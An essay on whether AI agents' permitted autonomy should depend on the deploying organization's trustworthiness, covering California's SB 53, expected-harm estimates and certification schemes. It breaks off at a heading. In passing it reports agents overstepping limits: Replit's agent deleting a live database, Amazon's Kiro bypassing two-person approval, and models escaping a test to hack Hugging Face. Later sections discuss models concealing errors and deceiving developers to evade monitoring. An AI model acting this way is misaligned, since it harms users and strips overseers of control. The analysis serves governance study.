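# Should permitted AI autonomy depend on how trustworthy the deploying organization is?

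## What it means to tie AI permissions to an organization

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. Most rules for agents base limits on what the underlying model can do or what people use it for. Limits could instead depend on the organization using the agent. The identity, competence and record of a company, hospital or agency would then determine how capable a model it may use and how much that model may do without a person's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programs like this for vetted customers, and financial regulators have long judged individuals in a similar way before letting them hold certain jobs.

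Suppose two organizations want to deploy the same AI agent, with the same model and tools, to read patients' messages, book and move appointments, and renew routine prescriptions without a clinician approving each step. One is a group of nine hospitals, where staff read a sample of the agent's actions every day and someone on each shift can switch it off. The other is a company in its fourth month with a dozen employees, none of whom is assigned to monitor the agent. Should both get the same permission?

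Most people would probably allow the hospital group's AI more autonomy. The reason would have to be the group's monitoring, because being a hospital guarantees very little. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analyzed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models (software that estimates, say, a patient's risk of readmission), 53.3 percent monitored most or all of the models once they were in use. The rest monitored some, few or none. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) gives a higher figure for the same year, 79 percent, which probably counts hospitals that monitored any of their models.

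Some hospitals adopted newer AI tools despite doing little to monitor their existing ones. Everson and colleagues also looked at hospitals that neither monitored most of their predictive models nor tested most of them for accuracy or bias. Of these, 28.2 percent already had a large language model in their patient records system. A year later, 77 percent of all US hospitals had adopted generative AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The figures are self-reported, and few of the tools were agents in the full sense. Still, an authority that gave extra freedom to hospitals as a class would give it to many that do not monitor most of the predictive models they already have.

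### The parties and the limits

Writers on AI do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. The difference matters little for permissions, because under either definition the system acts. An agent may move an appointment or renew a prescription by mistake, whereas a person can still ignore a chatbot's bad advice.

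The developer is the organization that trains the model. The deployer puts the model or agent into use, and may be the same organization. A compute provider rents out the chips and data centers on which models train and run. Both applicants in the example are deployers. A developer could refuse them access to the model, a compute provider could refuse to rent them machines, and either applicant could restrict its own agent.

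A capability threshold is a level of model ability above which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. Ability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often use the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An autonomy limit, by contrast, is the most independence an agent may have in a particular deployment, whatever it is technically able to do.

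In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice. They rank agents by the user's remaining role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. They also separate autonomy from what the agent is able to do. An agent that runs all day in the background unwatched has high autonomy even if it can call only a calculator. An agent with many tools can do far more, but has less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user for guidance. An organization's permission therefore has separate settings for which model it may use, which tools the agent may use, and how often a person must step in.

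A company can give an agent much less autonomy than it could handle. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, describe two of the company's agents. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They judge it capable of pursuing a goal through many steps unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a badly run repair job can corrupt downstream data systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice because a wrong choice of equipment can't be reversed once the equipment is in a well.

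Under this framework, an agent should never have more autonomy than the organization is prepared to answer for. ExxonMobil can also raise the agent's autonomy as it gets better at undoing errors, even if the agent hasn't changed. The permission therefore already depends on the organization. However, ExxonMobil grants it to itself, and a firm with poor judgment may well judge itself generously. It is harder to decide whether a developer, a compute provider or a government should set the limit from outside.

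*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, distinguishes three conditions: the system works, the law permits its use, and someone accountable has decided to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not establish the others. The new firm in the example might have a working agent and a lawful purpose but nobody who understands the remaining risk well enough to accept it.

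### Model, use or organization

A rule can be based on the model, the use or the organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate the first two, more familiar kinds with two failed American bills. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, was model-based. It would have required developers to submit safety plans for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Such a rule would treat the hospital group and the new firm alike, since both would run the same model and neither trained it.

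Texas's HB 1709 would have regulated AI by use. It required risk-management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The two applicants have the same use in mind, so they look alike under this bill too, except that it exempted small businesses. Because the exemption depended on size and not on monitoring, the organization with nobody watching its agent would probably have had fewer obligations than the hospitals.

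An entity-based rule applies because of some feature of the organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor such rules for the largest developers because they think much of the risk lies in how a firm conducts itself, not in any single model. Their example of a trigger is spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A rule can also combine different kinds of triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold for deciding which developers a law should cover: features of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of the model; the model's performance on tests; and the model's impact, such as the number of commercial users who depend on it.

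Most of these triggers settle what a developer must do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that capability thresholds have little bearing on who, further downstream, may obtain the capability. They propose three tiers of access:

- Models for learning, with deliberately modest abilities, would be open to anyone, even anonymously.
- Models for research and development would come with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
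- Models at or near the frontier would go only to vetted organizations, with full logs and a power to revoke access.

This scheme also considers autonomy, so an agent that acts for long periods with delegated authority moves toward the top tier even if its model is less capable. But the four scales used to assign a tier (capability, autonomy, the stakes of the domain, and declared use together with demonstrated safety) all describe the system. Someone judges the applicant's "organizational responsibility", as Toh and Jain call it, only afterwards. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) takes slightly more account of the organization by scoring a system for one specific deployment, with control and auditability among its five dimensions, but it still scores the system in its setting. To judge the organization, an authority first needs to know which of its qualities matter.

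### Intent, competence and accountability

"Trustworthy" covers three different properties of an organization. Good intent means it will not misuse the model. Competence means it can prevent errors and catch those that occur. Accountability means others can hold it responsible for harm and make it pay compensation.

The separation has a precedent in management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It treats trustworthiness as a property of the other party, made up of ability, benevolence and integrity, which can vary independently. The model concerns one person's trust in another at work, so it needs some adapting to fit a hospital group, but the three qualities can vary independently in organizations too. The founders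 of the new firm may be people who would never misuse an agent but would fail to notice for a week that it was renewing the wrong prescriptions. The hospital group may have excellent monitoring but also a billing department that would like the agent to exaggerate diagnoses.

In the same model, ability is specific to a domain. A hospital group that supervises an appointments agent well has given no evidence that it could supervise an agent that looks for security flaws in software. A permission based on competence should therefore specify the kind of work it covers.

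The list of ability, benevolence and integrity leaves out accountability because Mayer and colleagues treat penalties as a substitute for trust. They argue that two parties can cooperate without trust when outside controls will punish bad behavior, because little vulnerability remains. An authority that doubts a firm's intentions could therefore ask for insurance or a large deposit and rely on the firm's fear of losing money. This works less well against incompetence, since the threat of having to pay does little to deter a firm that does not foresee its errors. It also works poorly against a firm with no assets, which can close and leave the injured patients with nobody to sue.

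British financial regulation uses a similar division. The Financial Conduct Authority assesses people before they take up certain roles in financial firms. Its *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists the most important considerations as a person's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. If a breach came from lack of competence, the assessor considers whether training or experience has since fixed the problem, but dishonesty is always relevant, even in private life. The test applies to individuals, though, and a company is less stable because its owners and staff can all change while its name and record stay the same.

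Different checks assess different properties of an organization. An identity check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes KYC checks in which providers of large-scale computing would verify a customer's identity, collect a description of its AI project, compare its name with global watchlists and log its use of the machines. The description and the watchlist are weak evidence of intent, because a bad actor with a clean record can describe a harmless project. The log helps with accountability, because investigators would know whom to question after an incident, though they would need the customer's accounts or insurer to find out whether it could pay. None of these checks assesses competence, so the new firm would pass as easily as the hospital group.

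An audit is an examination of an organization's practices against stated criteria, by someone other than the people being examined. It mainly assesses competence. At a hospital, for example, an auditor can find out who reads the agent's logs, how long a shutdown takes, and whether anyone tested the model on the hospital's own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* illustrates why local testing matters with a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a maker of health-record software. In an outside evaluation, the model scored 0.63 at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was far below its advertised performance. A hospital can discover such a gap by testing the model on its own patients, and may otherwise keep relying on the advertised figure. Auditors may also find signs of bad intent, but a firm that means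 to deceive them will have prepared for the audit.

In deciding who gets access to their AI, developers have focused mostly on misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving advanced AI to people who defend computer networks, notes that developers often consider a capability's harmful uses without evaluating whether defenders can adopt it safely.

### Duties for large firms and freedoms for trusted ones

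An entity-based rule may impose duties on a firm because it is large, or grant it freedoms because it is trustworthy. Only a rule that grants freedoms makes permitted autonomy depend on trust. Most of the debate, including the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, concerns duties, and an argument for imposing duties does not automatically support granting freedoms.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, imposes duties on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some duties, such as writing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is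 controlled by it or is under the same control, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a company in two. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed it by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The law can identify the firms it covers without those audits, because coverage depends only on their revenue and training runs. A rule that granted freedoms would need audits or an equivalent, because without them the authority would have no grounds for distinguishing the hospital group from the new firm.

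A company near a revenue threshold also has a reason to look smaller than it is, while one near a trust threshold has a reason to look more careful than it is, and appearing careful is easier than reducing revenue. A regulator that imposes duties treats a large budget as a sign that a firm could cause serious harm, but an authority that grants freedoms might treat the same budget as a sign of competence. That reading has some justification, since *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models locally more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas do. The hospital group could reasonably owe more duties than the new firm and also have more freedom. But a budget is only a rough guide to whether anyone is watching the agent, and an authority that relied on it would shut out small organizations that monitor well.

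Ball and Ramakrishnan survey possible duties that range from disclosure to the kind of oversight nuclear plants face, where each site needs a licence to operate. The two kinds of rule overlap at this strict end, because a licence is a permission to run the plant.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A size threshold that misses a small but dangerous firm leaves it with a freedom it would have had without the law, whereas an authority that wrongly certifies a firm as trustworthy gives it a more capable model, or a looser autonomy limit, than it would otherwise have had. In the example, a wrong assessment would let the new firm's agent renew prescriptions with nobody watching.

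## When the organization changes the risk and when the model decides it

Letting trusted organizations give their agents more autonomy makes sense only if they cause less harm than others would with the same model. One can estimate the harm by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a serious error or misuse × chance that nobody catches it in time × size of the harm

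Suppose the agent in the example renews 1,000 prescriptions and makes a serious error in 0.1 percent of them, or one on average. At the hospital group, staff catch 95 percent of such errors before a patient takes the wrong medicine. Nobody at the new firm monitors the agent, but pharmacists and patients catch 60 percent. On average, 0.05 errors go uncaught at the hospital group and 0.4 at the new firm, eight times as many from the same model. If each uncaught error costs $50,000 in treatment and compensation, the expected cost is $2,500 for the group and $20,000 for the firm.

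The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small difference between good monitors can matter. Harm depends on the errors people miss, so raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 percent cuts harm by another factor of five. That difference is hard to measure. At one serious error per 1,000 renewals, the hospital group would need about 100,000 renewals to accumulate 100 errors, and to count them all it would have to find the ones its staff had missed.

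### Which factors the deployer controls

The deployer decides how many tasks to give the agent, and a trusted deployer may well give it more. If the hospital group's agent handled 8,000 renewals and the new firm's handled 1,000, each organization would expect 0.4 uncaught errors. An uncaught error would still be one-eighth as likely on each renewal at the hospital group, so an authority has to decide whether to limit the risk to each patient or the total risk.

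The developer has more influence over the chance of a serious error, because it trains the model and builds in the safeguards against misuse. A deployer can still lower that chance by testing the model on its own patients and restricting which employees can use it.

How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it. A hospital can likewise leave opioids off the list of drugs its agent may renew. The chance of catching an error in time depends largely on the agent's autonomy and on the number and skill of the people watching it.

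Lassiter and Bent list metrics for some of these quantities, covering how severe an agent's harms are, how often it violates policy, and how often people intervene. But a count of interventions leaves out the errors people missed, so it is a poor guide to the share of errors they catch.

Greater freedom can also lower the catch rate. Suppose the hospital group, once certified as trustworthy, replaces its daily review with a weekly one and its catch rate falls to 80 percent. It would then expect 0.2 uncaught errors per 1,000 renewals, four times as many as before. The authority should therefore judge the organization's likely catch rate under the new limit, because much of its present rate may be due to the restrictions it wants lifted.

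### When the harm comes before anyone can step in

Monitoring helps only if there is time to act on it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They separated cases in which the user took part in each step from high-autonomy cases, in which the agent worked alone between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred in both groups, but the high-autonomy cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. They conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how the deployer sets it up.

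Two of their cases show how little time there may be to intervene. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's high-level access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Reading the logs more often would probably have revealed the damage sooner but not prevented it. Tighter access might have prevented it, since an agent needs write access to a live database to delete it. The databases record failures but not successful tasks, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often either arrangement fails.

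The formula needs a small change to allow for such cases. Suppose some share of serious errors do their damage at once, while the rest leave time for someone to step in. Monitoring reduces only the rest. With one serious error expected per 1,000 tasks, and the same catch rates as before for errors that leave time, the numbers of uncaught errors are:

| Share of errors that do immediate harm | Deployer that catches 95% of the rest | Deployer that catches 60% of the rest | Ratio |
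|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The careful deployer loses more than half its advantage when only a tenth of errors do immediate harm, and all of it when every error does. An authority should therefore find out what an agent's worst errors would do, and how quickly, before giving an organization much credit for its monitoring.

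*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorizes it. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover when a well-run hospital sent it. The deployer can still add a check before the action. The OECD's scale of autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, distinguishes systems that proceed only after a person approves from systems that proceed unless a person stops them. If people must approve each payment, careful reviewers can catch errors that nobody could reverse later, and the hospital group regains its advantage. But requiring approval reduces the agent's autonomy, so this advantage does little to justify allowing more.

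### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating firms

The formula concerns organizations that use AI, but the most developed argument for basing rules on organizations concerns those that build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who make that argument, begin by explaining why training computation is a weak trigger for regulation. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through problems before answering and performed better when given more computation for that step. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in California's failed SB 1047.

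Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or release a model that keeps learning. Lawmakers could decide whether the extra computation counts in each case, but different states might decide differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist had raised the same worry after a series of workshops in 2023. They compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

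Toner and Fist also saw advantages in a computation threshold. Computation correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Those advantages have since weakened. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier ability while staying below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model runs. More models also cross a fixed threshold every year. Grok 3 became the first notable model above 10^26 operations in February 2025. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

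A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for abilities that would make it apply to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan then argue that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems a firm relies on for safety. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has such information. They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a manufacturer seldom makes a drug more dangerous after it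 has left the factory. American law accordingly regulates many financial institutions as firms and drugs as products.

They argue that rules on use would also miss some of these risks, because a tendency to deceive may arise in training, where users have little chance of detecting it. Such rules can also apply very broadly. They suggest that under Texas's HB 1709, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

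Regulators need information about what happens inside the firm because nobody yet knows which risks will matter most. A covered developer might have to regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report big decisions between those disclosures. The regulator would not need to decide whether an updated system counted as a new model.

Of these arguments, the one about risks outside the model applies best to deployers. A hospital's logs, access controls and night staff are part of the system the model works in, and they affect the chance of catching an error. The weaknesses of computation thresholds are much less relevant. They are a reason for regulators to look for another trigger, but they do not help regulators tell careful firms from careless ones.

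The $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counts only spending on broadly capable AI, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another sum or count only spending on computation. They do not propose giving a firm with a good record a more capable model or a looser autonomy limit. The trigger also would not cover the hospital group or the new firm, since neither develops frontier models.

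Ball came closer to rewarding trust in an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which proposed letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, but its agents would be no freer to act. The protection would also weaken a deterrent, so the certifiers would have to prevent at least as much misuse as the threat of lawsuits does. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which lists him as an adviser, Ball now works at OpenAI, one of the companies a spending trigger would cover.

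### California's two tests

California's SB 53 combines a test of the model with a test of the company. The law calls a developer over the 10^26-operation line a frontier developer, and one that is also over the $500 million revenue line a large frontier developer. The California Legislature gave each group different duties, of which these are the main ones:

| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
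|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts and intended uses | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments as well |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from its own internal use of its models | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

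A startup with a frontier model and revenue of $300 million would owe only the first two duties. A retailer with revenue of $50 billion and no such model would owe none of the duties. But if the retailer owned a small laboratory that trained one, the laboratory would count as a large frontier developer, because the revenue test includes the retailer's sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid of this kind, in which a model brings a firm under the law but the duties concern the firm's wider conduct. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the faults of a model-based trigger. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the computation a model uses while answering, which is what made o1 so strong.

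New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's law originally set a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and that Illinois uses the same definition. All three states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

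The definitions may still change. *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in carrying out the law. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well, but a test of trustworthiness would meet them poorly.

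### Large firms and small ones

One objection is that large firms are not necessarily careful. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of the law it had once opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon, whose Kiro agent caused the outage in China, 25 percent for its policy on pausing development until adequate controls are in place. Amazon had promised several times not to deploy a model without such controls, but that is a weaker commitment than stopping development. The score is for a written policy, so it is only indirect evidence of how Amazon behaves.

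This objection does little to weaken Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. They use spending to find the firms whose mistakes could be most serious, and they would want regulators to examine a careless large firm. But the objection is a strong reason not to grant freedoms on the basis of size.

Small firms can also do great harm. Suppose one company runs 1,000 tasks in which an uncaught error costs $10,000, and another runs 10 tasks in which it costs $10 million. If both companies make and catch errors at the same rates, the second's expected harm is ten times as large. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

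Ball and Ramakrishnan answer part of this objection. They expect existing legal rules on companies under common control to catch a large developer that splits itself up. If dangerous abilities spread widely among firms that really are small, they think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A separate set of rules might work if the number of smaller firms were manageable. Extending demanding rules to every small developer also has a drawback, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that startups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up launching products.

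When setting permissions, it is probably better to consider the harm a task could cause before the size of the applicant. A dozen people can do enough damage with the wrong tools to justify a strict limit, but they may need hardly any limit if they are using a harmless scheduling agent.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers cannot limit which organizations use an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its numerical parameters, or weights. Ball concedes in a footnote to his 2025 paper that developers of such models often cannot monitor how people use them. Developers also cannot guarantee most other safeguards, because a malicious user with the weights can remove those safeguards, often with very little computation. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

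SB 53 covers a developer that releases a frontier model for others to copy or modify, because its definition of deployment includes such releases. But it puts no duties on someone who only downloads and runs the model. This is a serious gap for any scheme based on trust. After a download, the deployer controls the safeguards as well as the tools and monitoring, so its intentions and competence matter more than they would if the developer were still involved. The developer also can no longer cut off the deployer's access.

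Authorities would still have some power. A regulator can inspect a hospital that runs a downloaded model, and the hospital has a license and a reputation to lose. The threat of losing these means little to an anonymous group with its own computers. Compute providers might identify some groups that need to rent machines, but not those that already own enough.

Restricting the most capable models also remains useful while downloadable models are weaker, though this advantage may be brief. Ball expected in 2025 that any expensive AI capability would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and so available to many more people. Restricting access would then mainly delay its spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use some of that time to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably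 outweighed the added risks at the time, and he does not conclude that developers should stop releasing them, though he expected that this balance could change.

### Models that misbehave whoever runs them

A model might also cause harm that its deployer could not reasonably prevent. The example so far has assumed that the agent makes honest mistakes, which a careful reader of the logs can find. A 95 percent catch rate for those mistakes doesn't help much if the model conceals what it has done. If both deployers catch only 10 percent of concealed errors, each expects 0.9 uncaught errors for every one the model makes, and the hospital group's daily reviews give it no advantage over the other deployer in catching them.

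Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about deception in training supports this objection, because a hospital is even less able than a developer to find a tendency that training has produced. The Hugging Face incident is also worrying, since OpenAI presumably knew far more about its models than any customer would. California's legislators seem to have taken the possibility seriously. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. But a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

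The deployer can still limit what a deceptive agent can reach. An agent with no access to the payment system, for example, cannot easily steal money. But this protection comes from restricting the agent, so it disappears if the authority grants wider access because of the deployer's good record. The safest rule for a model that might conceal its actions is to set a maximum level of autonomy based on tests of the model itself, and let the deployer's record affect the permission only below that maximum.

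## How an organization's autonomy limit is set, raised and withdrawn

An authority needs a way to set and later change each organization's autonomy limit if it is to give the hospital group and the new firm different ones. Published schemes offer parts of such a procedure. Some fix a maximum for the agent, ExxonMobil's lets a company choose its own limit, and a Utah program loosens a company's limit as its record grows.

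### Certifying the agent

An independent body could record the maximum in an autonomy certificate. Feng and colleagues describe this as a digital document that specifies the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the frontier model evaluator METR, or a company.

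The levels are the five user roles introduced earlier, which differ in how the user can intervene. An operator directs the work, and the agent acts only on request. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant can comment on the work or pause it, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

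A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will operate at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. In the method that Feng and colleagues sketch, testers first give the agent a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as a level 5 agent, which needs only an observer. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with someone giving approvals, then with someone giving advice, and so on until it succeeds. This shows the least human involvement the agent needs to do the job. An agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round however able it is, so the test measures its design as well as its ability.

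The certificate does not depend on the quality of the deployer. In the examples given, the agent's environment is the software around it. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would require a new certificate, but replacing the night staff would not. The hospital group and the new firm could therefore hold identical certificates.

This matters most at level 4, where safety depends on the approver. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at that level. If an employee of the new firm approves 300 renewals an hour without reading them, the agent has a level 4 certificate but in practice operates at level 5.

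Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a similar certificate tied to one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. Agents with more autonomy would be tested on more scenarios and need a higher score to pass. The autonomy level comes from the agent's configuration, so this scheme does not assess the deployer either.

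One bank's experience suggests that permitted autonomy should depend on how trustworthy the deploying organization is. At the bank, in Vietnam, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The law made the bank, not the vendor, liable for the missed matches. Testing may also leave large gaps. In a trial across four industries, a method that generates test scenarios from formal descriptions of each industry's rules covered 48.3 percent of the regulatory requirements. The most common alternative, which uses invented customers, covered 33.1 percent.

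### ExxonMobil's two scales

The framework that Zheng and colleagues developed at ExxonMobil brings the organization into the decision. It rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. The capability rating caps the permission:

| Capability | Highest permission | What people do at that permission |
|---|---|---|
| C1: returns a result when called | A1 | Carry out the task, calling the agent for single steps |
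| C2: reasons well enough to advise | A2 | Make the decisions and take every action themselves |
| C3: plans and uses tools to finish a set task | A3 | Supervise, with approval, a way to undo actions or another safeguard |
| C4: plans and completes open-ended work toward a goal | A4 | Set goals and constraints in advance and handle exceptions |
| C5: runs a whole operation and adapts | A5 | Set policies |

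In the framework's flowchart, reviewers rate the agent's capability and then ask whether the risk at a permitted level is acceptable. They consider how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level, down to A1, where people have full control. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

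In the agent that repairs gaps in drilling data, for example, each part rates only C3, but together the parts find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system rates C4. That rating made A4 possible, but ExxonMobil refused to allow A4 because it was not prepared to leave such an important data platform to an unsupervised agent.

The company chose A3 instead, partly because staff can check the results independently, each part takes only three or four reasoning steps, and the repairs are reversible. A2, where the agent would only recommend repairs, was also workable, and the company could return to it if conditions worsened.

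Reversibility depends on the organization as well as the action. Zheng and colleagues call the repairs reversible but warn that an unsupervised one could silently degrade the data. An organization can't undo an error until it notices it, so the same repair may be easy to reverse at a firm that checks its data daily and almost impossible to reverse at one that checks quarterly.

Other companies that adopt the framework would also set their own limits, based on their own assessments of acceptable risk. Another firm could follow every step and give the same agent A4. Zheng and colleagues have yet to study how much reviewers' judgments vary. ExxonMobil has a good reason to be strict with this agent because corrupted data would harm the company itself. A firm has less reason to be strict when the harm would fall on patients or other outsiders.

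### Permissions that lapse with the evidence

A limit can become too generous even if nobody changes the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system in which an agent's authority shrinks or grows as the evidence for it changes. Whoever authorizes the agent first declares a ceiling. Below the ceiling, authority depends on evidence such as test results, and each piece of evidence must meet two conditions:

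evidence counts = it is still valid *and* it applies to present conditions

current authority = what the policy allows on the evidence that counts, never more than the ceiling

If an agent that trades shares passed its tests in calm markets, the results would still be genuine during a severe market disruption, but they would no longer apply. The system could then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require approval for each one or restrict the agent to recommendations. It could restore the agent's earlier authority once there is applicable evidence again.

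Approvals granted before the change also need to lapse. Shajari's system gives the agent's authority a version number, which increases by one whenever that authority is raised or lowered. For example, an agent might receive approval for an order under version 41, and new evidence might then reduce its trading limit, creating version 42, while the order waits in a queue. When the order reaches the front, software rejects it because the version numbers differ, and the agent needs a new approval under version 42. This works only if the system detects the change in conditions and checks the number at the last step before the trade.

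An authority could apply the same test to evidence about a deployer. Suppose the hospital group has shown that its night staff catch 95 percent of serious errors when two people are on duty. If one of the two resigns, the result is still genuine but no longer describes the night shift. The agent's limit should fall that night rather than at the next annual review.

Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading. The prototype reduced and restored authority as intended, and it rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. These results suggest that the mechanism can work in software, but Shajari acknowledges that they do not establish that it prevents harm in other fields. Someone still has to write the policy that sets how much authority a given piece of evidence supports.

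### Utah's prescribing pilots

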